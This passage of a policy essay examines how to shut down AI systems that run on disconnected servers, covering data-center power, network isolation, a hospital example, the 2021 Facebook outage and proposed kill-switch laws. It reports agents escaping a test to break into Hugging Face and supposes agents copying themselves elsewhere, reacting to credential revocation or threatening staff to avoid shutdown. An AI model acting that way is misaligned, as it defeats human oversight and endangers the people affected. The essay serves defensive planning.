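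A utility that disconnected one of these sites would probably trigger the same switch. Suppose the site has enough diesel to run everything for 48 hours. If its operator kept only the agent running, and that took 5 percent of the usual power, the diesel could last up to 40 days. It would run out sooner in practice because generators are less efficient at low load, but officials would still have to block fuel deliveries and wait.

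Hale (2026), in *US Energy Dept tells data centers to use backup generators during heatwave*, reports that the US Energy Department asked East Coast data centers to run on their backup generators in July to free up electricity for air conditioning. Vincent (2026), in *Power First*, describes on-site generation becoming a permanent supply for AI data centers. Cutting the grid connection does even less to stop a system at a site that normally makes its own electricity.

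### The legal obstacles

The laws governing the US grid have no provision for urgently disconnecting an industrial site because of what its computers are doing to people far away, according to Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), a report on the Brown paper. Officials might eventually get a court order, but an AI agent running there could copy itself to another site while they waited.

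In September 2026, a federal appeals court threw out an Energy Department order that had delayed the closure of a Michigan coal plant. The court found that the department had read "emergency" too broadly (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*). The ruling suggests that courts may not let the government stretch its existing emergency powers. It doesn't settle whether the department could disconnect a customer in a real emergency, because the case was about keeping a power plant open.

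A local government could obtain the authority to cut off a data center's electricity before an emergency. AI Now Institute's *Infrastructure Risk* proposes that cities approve a data center's energy supply only if they can temporarily shut it off when residents need the electricity. A similar clause could allow a shutoff when an AI system is dangerous, but it would also have to cover the data center's own generators.

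### Cutting power after the batteries

The best place to cut the power is between the batteries and the computers. Many computer rooms have an emergency power-off button, installed for fires, that disconnects both the outside supply and the batteries. Without one, the amount of work depends on how the building is wired. NERC describes central battery systems of 2 to 5 megawatts and small ones of 3 to 4 kilowatts in the racks with the computers. Turning off a 40-megawatt site could mean opening about ten large switches if the batteries are central, or visiting 10,000 small units if they are in the racks.

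An operator who knows which machines the agent uses can stop only those and leave other customers' machines running. But Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) points out that powerful AI systems run across many computers, so pulling one plug doesn't stop them. The operator needs an up-to-date map of which customer is using which rack.

### Isolating a system on purpose

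Staff can also partition a system deliberately by disconnecting the network and leaving the power on. This stops an agent from sending emails, moving money or breaking into other computers, and it preserves what is in the machine's memory for investigators.

Cutting a hospital server's external network connection doesn't stop the agent from acting on anything still connected to it, such as the scan queue, so staff also have to disconnect the server from the hospital's internal network.

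Isolation also cuts off telemetry and further commands from the vendor, so staff should phone the vendor before they unplug anything. The server can't renew its license while isolated, so the license's expiry serves as a backstop if nobody switches the model off.

Each extra network link makes a site harder to isolate. Suppose each internet carrier serving a site has a 95 percent chance of cutting its connection promptly and completely. With four carriers, the chance that all succeed is 0.95^4, or about 81 percent. With ten, it is 60 percent. Disconnecting the agent's machines inside the building, where their cables meet, is therefore better than asking every carrier to cut off the building. Staff should also look for mobile modems and Wi-Fi.

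### The order of the steps

Suppose the hospital wants to stop the agent that orders its supplies. A cautious order would be:

1. The vendor tells outside companies to reject the agent's credentials. It can do this even if the hospital is already offline.
2. Hospital staff copy the logs to a storage device that the agent can't reach. They also turn off any program that would restart the agent on another server.
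3. They disconnect the server from every network.
4. They check that it is cut off, by sending it a test request from another machine and watching for traffic on its network ports. They then copy its memory.
5. They shut the server down, unplug it and attach a numbered seal to the power sockets.

For the scan reader, staff would start the fallback before step 3.

Revoking the agent's credentials comes before isolating it because the agent may have accounts, queued tasks or sub-agents outside the hospital that isolation doesn't affect. The hospital also needs a working connection if it has to revoke some of those credentials itself. The agent could notice the revocation and react, perhaps by copying itself elsewhere, so staff should be standing at the network cable, ready to unplug it, when the vendor starts revoking credentials.

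Staff have to isolate the server before copying its memory because the copy takes time. A server whose eight AI chips hold 80 gigabytes each has 640 gigabytes of chip memory, which takes more than five minutes to copy at two gigabytes a second. An agent that was still online could do a lot in that time. Powering the server down before the copy would erase the memory. If the model runs in a confidential virtual machine, staff can't read its memory and can skip the copy.

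If the agent is doing serious harm, staff should disconnect it immediately, even though they may lose some evidence. The vendor can revoke the outside credentials afterward.

### Facebook's outage of October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook lost contact with its data centers. According to Facebook (2021), an engineer doing routine maintenance ran a command to check the capacity of its backbone, the private network that joins its data centers. The command took down every connection in the backbone. A tool that checks such commands should have blocked this one but had a bug.

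The failure then spread to Facebook's DNS servers, which translate web names into the numerical addresses that computers use. Each server was programmed to withdraw from the internet if it couldn't reach the data centers, since that normally means its own connection is faulty. With the whole backbone down, all of them withdrew, so the rest of the internet couldn't find them even though they were still working.

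Many of the tools that Facebook's engineers used to investigate outages depended on DNS, so those failed too. The out-of-band network, a separate route for reaching equipment when the main one is down, was also unavailable. Facebook had to send engineers to the buildings, where strict security slowed them down. Once inside, they had to work on hardware and routers that Facebook had deliberately made difficult to modify. The outage began at about 11:39 am Eastern time and lasted until the evening, according to Communications of the ACM.

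The engineers also had to turn everything back on carefully. Power use at individual data centers had fallen by tens of megawatts, and a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. They had practiced for this in "storm" drills, in which Facebook takes a service, a data center or a whole region offline, but they had never practiced losing the entire backbone.

Facebook still thought its strict security was worth a slower recovery from a rare accident. That seems right for a company that intruders attack every day. Stopping a machine also takes less access than repairing one, because a person with a key to the room can unplug a server without logging in. So the hospital can keep its software locked down, as long as someone on every shift can open the server room.

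### A backup route that works

Facebook didn't explain why its out-of-band network failed. In *FB Outage AAR I* (2021), a mailing-list discussion among network engineers, one participant guessed that staff didn't have the backup equipment's numerical addresses and were relying on DNS to look them up. That would be an easy mistake to make. A backup link is little help if people need the main network to find it, log in to it or unlock the room it is in.

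The hospital could use a mobile modem connected to the server's management controller, a small separate computer that can switch the server on and off. The modem needs its own battery and a carrier that doesn't share cables with the main link. Staff and the vendor need its address on paper. They also need a local username and password, because the hospital's central login service may be down. These credentials should work only on this device, and staff should change them after every use.

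A misbehaving agent could also use the modem to connect outside the building. The controller should therefore accept commands only from the modem's side, and staff should unplug the modem when they isolate the server.

### Who may stop the model

The hospital should decide before an outage who can stop the model without asking permission. This could be the senior radiologist on duty or the night manager, with named deputies. They would follow written rules on when to act, such as when the vendor phones with a recall, or when the model fails a test on old scans or keeps running after its lease has ended.

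Some organizations require two people to agree before anyone takes a dangerous step. This protects against one person's mistake or malice but makes a quick response less likely. Suppose each authorized person has an 80 percent chance of being reachable within ten minutes, independently of the others:

| Rule for stopping the model | Chance of a stop within ten minutes |
|---|---|
| Either of two people | 96 percent |
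| Both of two people | 64 percent |
| Any two of five people | 99 percent |

The hospital has a fallback for sorting scans, so it could let one person stop the model but require two to restart it. A power grid, where a mistaken stop could cause a blackout, would do better to require any two of five authorized people to agree to a stop. Two of them would be less likely to be available in a storm that kept several at home.

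A caller who claims to be from the vendor may be an impostor, particularly now that AI can imitate voices. To check, the hospital could keep a list of single-use codes in a sealed envelope. The caller would read out the next code, and a staff member would compare it with the list. The envelope would also contain the local password, the vendor's phone numbers and a photograph showing which cables to pull. The instructions should be on paper because an agent with access to the hospital's files could edit a digital copy. If the seal is broken, someone may have seen the codes and the password, so staff should replace them.

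Staff also need to practice. Twice a year, the hospital could disconnect a spare server during a night shift and time how long they take to stop the model and start the fallback. Facebook's experience suggests making some drills harsher than seems necessary, with the phones, electronic door locks and central login service also out of use.

### Confirming the stop from far away

Until the vendor has evidence of the stop, it should list the model as possibly still running. If the phones work, the vendor could read out a random number and ask staff to write it on a card and send a photograph of the card beside the seal. Like a nonce, the number shows that the photograph isn't an old one. It doesn't prove that the photograph shows the right server, and a dishonest hospital could now generate the photograph with AI.

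A sealed electricity meter on a server's circuit would show whether the server had run for long, since one that draws 5 kilowatts uses 120 kilowatt-hours a day. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think it would be difficult to tell from power use what kind of work a chip is doing if its owner wants to hide it. Checking that a chip is doing no work should be easier, although the owner could move it to a circuit without a meter.

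An inspector who can travel to the site can compare the server's serial numbers with the vendor's records, check the seals and meter, and collect the logs. Scher and Thiergart write that inspectors could count chips and install cameras in data centers with existing technology. They also expect interviews and whistleblower programs to work well. A night-shift technician, for example, may know about a second server that isn't in any records.

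### If local people refuse, are absent or are coerced

Staff may not want to stop a system they depend on. Second Thoughts' *Would We Really Shut Down A Misbehaving AI?* argues that people would be unlikely to press an off button even if it worked, and cites the OpenAI board's 2023 attempt to fire Sam Altman. He returned within days, after most of the company's employees threatened to leave. Firing a chief executive is very different from unplugging a server, but a technician who stopped a profitable system on weak evidence could face similar pressure. Written authority to stop the system and a promise not to punish anyone who does so in good faith would help.

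This won't help if the hospital's managers have decided to keep the model. The vendor then has to go to court or wait for the lease to end.

In other cases nobody is on site, because some data centers run without staff at night, and the nearest technician may be an hour's drive away. Software can act sooner. After an incident in which AI agents escaped their controls and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, OpenAI began working toward "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues", according to Axios. A shutdown program could still work during a network partition if it ran in the same building as the agent and controlled the power, but it would stop only behavior it could identify as dangerous.

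A criminal, or an AI agent that has found embarrassing emails, could also threaten the person who operates the switch. The hospital could give staff a second code that sounds normal on the phone but lets them warn the vendor that they are under threat. If every restart required a new license from the vendor, anyone who threatened staff after the model had stopped would have less to gain.

### Copies on other machines

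Stopping a system at one site does not stop a copy running somewhere else. Colgan and colleagues accept that pulling the plug is unlikely to work on an agent that can move faster than people can detect it and give the order.

How fast an AI system can move to another machine depends partly on how much data it must copy. Copying a terabyte of weights takes more than two hours at one gigabit a second, but only 80 seconds at 100 gigabits a second. A limit on outgoing traffic can therefore give staff time to react. An agent that uses a hosted model can leave the weights behind and move in seconds, because it needs only its notes, its instructions and another account with the same provider.

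Finding a copy in an unknown location is much harder than switching off a known server. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking AI chips from the factory instead of searching for secret data centers, which may be difficult to detect. The hospital's search is smaller and should cover the spare server, the backup disks and any computer on which researchers have tested the model.

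## What shutdown laws assume about connection

A vendor that can't persuade a hospital to switch off the vendor's model may look to the law for help. In 2026, lawmakers in Washington and Sacramento proposed several measures for shutting down dangerous AI systems. Most would require the developer to do the shutdown, which it can do easily only on machines it can reach.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

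Representatives Ted Lieu (D-California) and Nathaniel Moran (R-Texas) introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) as H.R. 9917 on 23 July. Days earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. In August, Lieu said Congress needed to pass the bill that year (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The official record shows no action on the bill since its introduction. The text on Lieu's website is dated 13 July, so the introduced version may differ slightly.

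The Secretary of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules through the cybersecurity agency CISA. Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, those rules would have to require covered companies to maintain four technical abilities. Suppose the hospital's vendor is one of these companies:

| Ability | Hosted model | Hospital's copy while the link is down |
|---|---|---|
| Stop inference | The developer halts its servers | The lease ends, or someone on site stops the model |
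| End users' access | The developer closes their accounts | The hospital controls its own accounts |
| Suspend a risky account or pattern of use | The developer blocks it | A local monitor blocks it, if it already has the rule |
| Shut the system down | The developer removes the model from its servers | The lease ends, or someone on site switches it off |

The bill doesn't mention network failures. A vendor could argue that it maintains the ability to stop the hospital's model because it can do so whenever the link works. A regulator could reply that an ability the hospital can remove by unplugging a cable doesn't count.

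Another clause excuses a technical defect if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That would cover the hospital's ordinary outages, which average two hours, but a vendor might also use it to excuse an overrun of nearly a month.

The Secretary would also have to consider requiring milder steps, such as throttling a model, disabling one of its capabilities, suspending it, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to adopt any of them. If the rules did include a return to an earlier version, they would need to require the vendor to store that version on site.

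### Orders, confirmation and fines

The bill would let the Secretary order a company to act after a "covered incident". The process has four steps:

1. The Secretary consults the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, and orders a proportionate response.
2. The company carries out the order, preserves the model's weights and telemetry, and notifies users as far as practicable.
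3. The company confirms to the Secretary that it has carried out the order.
4. The Secretary verifies this through an audit, telemetry, an on-site inspection or another forensic review.

A partition causes problems at every step after the first. The most useful telemetry may be in a log at the hospital, where the vendor can't preserve it. The vendor also can't see whether the model has stopped, though with a five-hour lease it could confirm this once the lease had run out. The Secretary would still need evidence that the lease works, and without telemetry, that probably means sending an inspector. The bill would let the Secretary demand documents and testimony, but it doesn't expressly require a customer to let an inspector into its server room.

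A company that broke the rules could be fined up to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day if it defied an order. At the higher maximum, 25 days of fines would cost $500 million, the minimum yearly revenue for a company to be covered by the bill. The Secretary would have to consider good-faith efforts, so a vendor that had tried everything to reach the hospital would probably pay less. The prospect of a fine gives vendors a reason to build in leases before a connection is lost.

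The fault at the hospital might not count as a covered incident at first. One kind of incident is unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. Another is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. Ranking bleeds as routine looks more like an error than a goal, so the Secretary might have no power to act until ten patients had died. The vendor could still stop renewing the license on its own initiative.

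The definition also includes sabotaging or interfering with a lawful instruction to shut a system down, and it doesn't require the AI system to be the one interfering. A hospital that unplugged its network connection to block a stop order might therefore cause a covered incident, but the Secretary's order would still go to the vendor.

### Whether the bill covers an on-premises copy

The bill applies only to a company that meets three tests. First, the company must operate a covered AI system or a larger system that incorporates one. A covered AI system is one whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at cloud prices. Second, the company must make the technology available to others through "a programmatic interface, hosted service, or other similar mechanism". Third, it must have earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year. The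 hospital clearly fails the revenue test, so only the vendor could have any duties.

One reading excludes the hospital's copy. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. The specific items here, a programmatic interface and a hosted service, both let customers use a model without possessing it. A hospital that receives the weights does possess the model, and the hospital, not the vendor, operates that copy.

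Nikki Bhargava, a lawyer at Reed Smith, described a similar market in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*. Bhargava thinks the bill targets the developers of the most advanced models and the first companies to build systems on them. Customers can't simply shut the systems off, Bhargava said, because "we're not dealing with on-prem capabilities anymore". That describes most customers, but vendors now sell closed models that run in customers' own buildings.

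The other reading relies on the fact that the three tests apply to companies, not to individual copies. A vendor that also runs a large hosted service passes them whatever it delivers to the hospital. The hospital's copy must also be a covered technology "of" that vendor, and it's natural to read it that way if the vendor owns the weights and only licenses them. The hospital's software probably also sends scans to the model through a programmatic interface, and the bill doesn't specify whose building the server must be in.

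Earlier California bills were more clearly limited to models that developers controlled. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut down such models. A 2025 California State Assembly committee analysis of its successor, SB 53, describes a milder duty to disclose whether a developer could shut down a model "under their control". The federal bill has no such limit. Its drafters may have wanted to cover copies outside the developer's control, or may not have thought about them.

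The bill would require the Secretary to update the definitions every year, and one factor to consider is how a developer makes a model's weights available. This factor could support either reading, because the Secretary might use it to include encrypted copies on customers' servers or to exclude weights that anyone can download. Lieu's remarks in August concerned "advanced closed-weight models", but closed models aren't always hosted. Google's Gemini, for example, can run on a sealed, disconnected server.

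The second reading seems stronger for a vendor that also hosts models and keeps ownership of encrypted weights than for one that sells only on-premises systems. The duty would be impossible to carry out for published weights. AWS's position is clearer than most because its own staff operate the machines it installs in customers' buildings. The Secretary could settle most of these cases in the first set of rules.

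### California's proposals

Newsom returned to the idea of a kill switch on 18 September 2026, in an executive order that revived parts of the vetoed bill (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). The order asked experts to consider a shutoff but didn't require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). Five days later, Newsom named the panel: Jason Goldman, a former White House digital chief; Gillian Hadfield, who studies AI alignment and regulation; Alondra Nelson, a former head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, who studies the governance of new technology (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order*, 2026).

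California published recommendations on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026), a republished CalMatters story, reports that the state's power would apply when a company refused to act. Developers of large systems would also have to demonstrate that they could shut those systems down.

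A demonstration is better evidence than a promise to maintain the ability to shut a system down. But if the developer demonstrates a shutdown in its own data center, with every link working, the state doesn't learn whether a shutdown would work on the hospital's server. The state could ask for a second demonstration on a disconnected copy.

The panel also wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. The federal bill would allow 15 days from when the company learns of the incident. Neither deadline helps much if the hospital is cut off and nobody there tells the vendor what happened.

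These are still recommendations. California's legislators can introduce new bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work on legislation after taking office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

On 19 November, Representatives Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy released an outline of a newer proposal, the SAFE AI Act, which would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* (2026) points out that neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence would justify an order.

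### The European stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act instead requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can bring them to a halt in a safe state with a stop button or a similar procedure. The organization using the system assigns those people. The Act lists emergency patient triage as a high-risk use, so the hospital's model would probably qualify if the hospital were in Europe.

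A stop button in the radiology department works without an outside connection. Pressing it also has to leave the system in a safe state, so the hospital needs another way to sort the scans. But Article 14 doesn't give the provider a way to press the button remotely. The article therefore handles accidental disconnections well but does little about a hospital that wants to keep its model. Article 20 of the Act requires a provider that finds its system breaks the rules to correct, withdraw, disable or recall it, as appropriate. The provider could disable a connected copy remotely, but to disable a disconnected one it would need the hospital's help or a permission to run that expires.

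The AI Act has been in force since 2024, but its parts take effect at different times. Most of the rules for listed high-risk uses were originally due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

| Measure | Who would stop the system | Stage |
|---|---|---|
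| AI Kill Switch Act | The developer, on its own initiative or on a federal order | Introduced in July 2026 |
| California's recommendations | The developer, on a state order if it refuses to act | Awaiting a bill |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | People on site | Law, with a phased start |

### The June 2026 order as a test

The closest thing to a real test of a government shutdown came in June, when a Commerce Department order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that two of the country's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. The department used its export control powers, so the government could already force a shutdown without a kill switch law.

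The order worked quickly because Anthropic complied and the models ran on machines that it or its cloud partners controlled. Nobody had to find a server, enter a building or wait for a license to run out. The episode is good evidence that a government can stop a hosted model when the developer cooperates, but not that it can do so when the developer refuses or can't reach every copy.

Suppose a company had been running Fable 5 on its own disconnected server. A copy with a 24-hour lease would have stopped within a day of its last renewal, while one with a one-year license file could have kept running throughout the suspension. On 1 July, the leased copy would have stayed off until a new license reached the server, even though the government had lifted the order.

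A narrower shutdown might have been easier on the customer's premises. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign nationals, but a company usually knows more about its own employees, so it could have blocked some and let the others continue. Someone would have had to tell the customer about the order, and the customer would have had to be willing to do this.

### Who may order a stop

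Supporters of a federal power to shut down AI models think developers shouldn't be the only ones who decide. A developer loses money when it shuts down a popular model, while other people may be harmed if it doesn't. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that advanced models "should never be deployed without a reliable off switch" (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*).

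Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it remains dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified. They also cite a poll in which half of US adults wanted AI development paused, so officials may face public pressure to act before they have much evidence.

Triggers are hard to define, and the AI Kill Switch Act might not cover the incident that prompted it. The bill excludes events during structured testing, and OpenAI's models escaped during a test. The Secretary could argue that the exclusion stopped applying when the models reached Hugging Face's real systems, but OpenAI could dispute that.

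Officials could also use a shutdown power to punish a company. A judge found that the Pentagon had probably used its supply chain label to punish Anthropic, and a shutdown could do more damage more quickly.

The bill has some safeguards against this. The Secretary's orders must be proportionate, and the Secretary must report each one to Congress. A company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. If the Secretary doesn't decide within five days, the request fails. The company also has 60 days to challenge the order in a federal appeals court in Washington.

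Only the company can use these appeals, not the hospital, although a mistaken shutdown may harm the hospital's patients. The order also has no end date, so it could outlast the emergency unless the Secretary or a court lifted it. Congress could make each order expire after two weeks unless the Secretary renewed it with fresh reasons.

TechTarget reports that some companies already ask for kill-switch powers in their contracts with AI vendors. Letting the hospital stop its own model is much less controversial than letting outsiders stop it, since the hospital can already unplug the server.

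### When declining to renew works like an order

A vendor can stop a leased model by not renewing the lease. This affects a hospital using the model in the same way as a stop order, but the safeguards in the AI Kill Switch Act apply only to orders.

Suppose an official privately urges the vendor to stop renewing the hospital's license. The vendor agrees, and the model stops five hours later. The Secretary hasn't issued an order, so there is no report to Congress and nothing to challenge under the bill. The vendor might also stop renewing the license over a price dispute and call it a safety measure. If a regulator held one of the keys needed for renewal, it could stop the model by not answering a request.

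A law could treat a deliberate refusal to renew as an order. The vendor would have to sign a refusal that gave its reasons and named whoever had asked for it, and send copies to the hospital and the regulator. The hospital could then appeal. While the link was down, the refusal couldn't reach the hospital's server, but the vendor could still notify the hospital by phone or courier. If the vendor refused without giving notice, the hospital would have grounds for a complaint when it found out.

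Lawmakers would also have to decide whether the model could run during an appeal. If the vendor had to keep renewing the license during a five-day appeal, even a five-hour lease would allow an overrun of more than five days. If the model had to stay off, the vendor could deprive the hospital of it for five days without good reason. The first rule might suit disputes over payment, and the second might suit disputes over safety. To discourage vendors from calling every dispute a safety matter, the law could make them pay for the hospital's extra staff if they lost the appeal.

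### A rule that inspectors could test

None of the American proposals would be easy to apply to a disconnected system as they stand. A rule for such systems could state three things that an inspector can check. The figures here are the ones from the hospital example:

| Requirement | For the hospital | How to test it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum overrun | Ranking stops within 5 hours and 5 minutes of the last renewal | Cut the link just after a renewal and time the stop |
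| Lapse behavior | The fallback starts when ranking stops, and ranking resumes only with a new license and staff approval | Send test scans and check their order before and after the lapse |
| Drills | Two a year, one at a time the inspector chooses | Compare the logs with the inspector's own record |

The overrun limit has to cover everything the vendor has authorized in advance, including fallback versions, grace periods, stored licenses and license servers inside the building. The hospital's system can fall back to version 7 and has week-long permission for highlighting, so ranking could take about 17 hours to stop and the whole system a week. A vendor that reported only the five-hour lease would give the regulator the wrong number. Regulators could set a separate limit for each function, based on the harm it can do.

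Staff should run the drill on a spare server or have the fallback ready, so that the test doesn't harm patients. The inspector should also restart the server, set its ordinary clock back and restore an old copy of its disk, to check that none of these extends the lease. Another test should block only the license messages and leave the rest of the network working, because a program that checks for any internet connection might treat this as normal service.

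A few successful drills are weak evidence of reliability. If one hospital passed 20 in a row, which would take ten years, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14 percent, at 95 percent confidence. If 300 hospitals with the same system each passed two drills in a year, that upper limit would fall to about half a percent, provided that the hospitals didn't share a fault the drills had missed. Regulators should therefore pool the results. The AI Kill Switch Act would exempt nonpublic information that companies submit from freedom-of-information requests, so the Secretary might need to publish a summary for other hospitals to learn from a failure.

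Drills mostly find honest mistakes. A hospital that planned to get around the lease could pass every drill, then remove the lease check just before disconnecting the system. Where the owner has a strong reason to cheat, the rule would also need to require protected hardware, and an inspector would have to check for tampering.

For open-weight models, the rule would have to apply to the organization running the model instead of the developer. The AI Kill Switch Act would rarely cover these organizations, since few companies earn $500 million a year from another developer's open-weight model.
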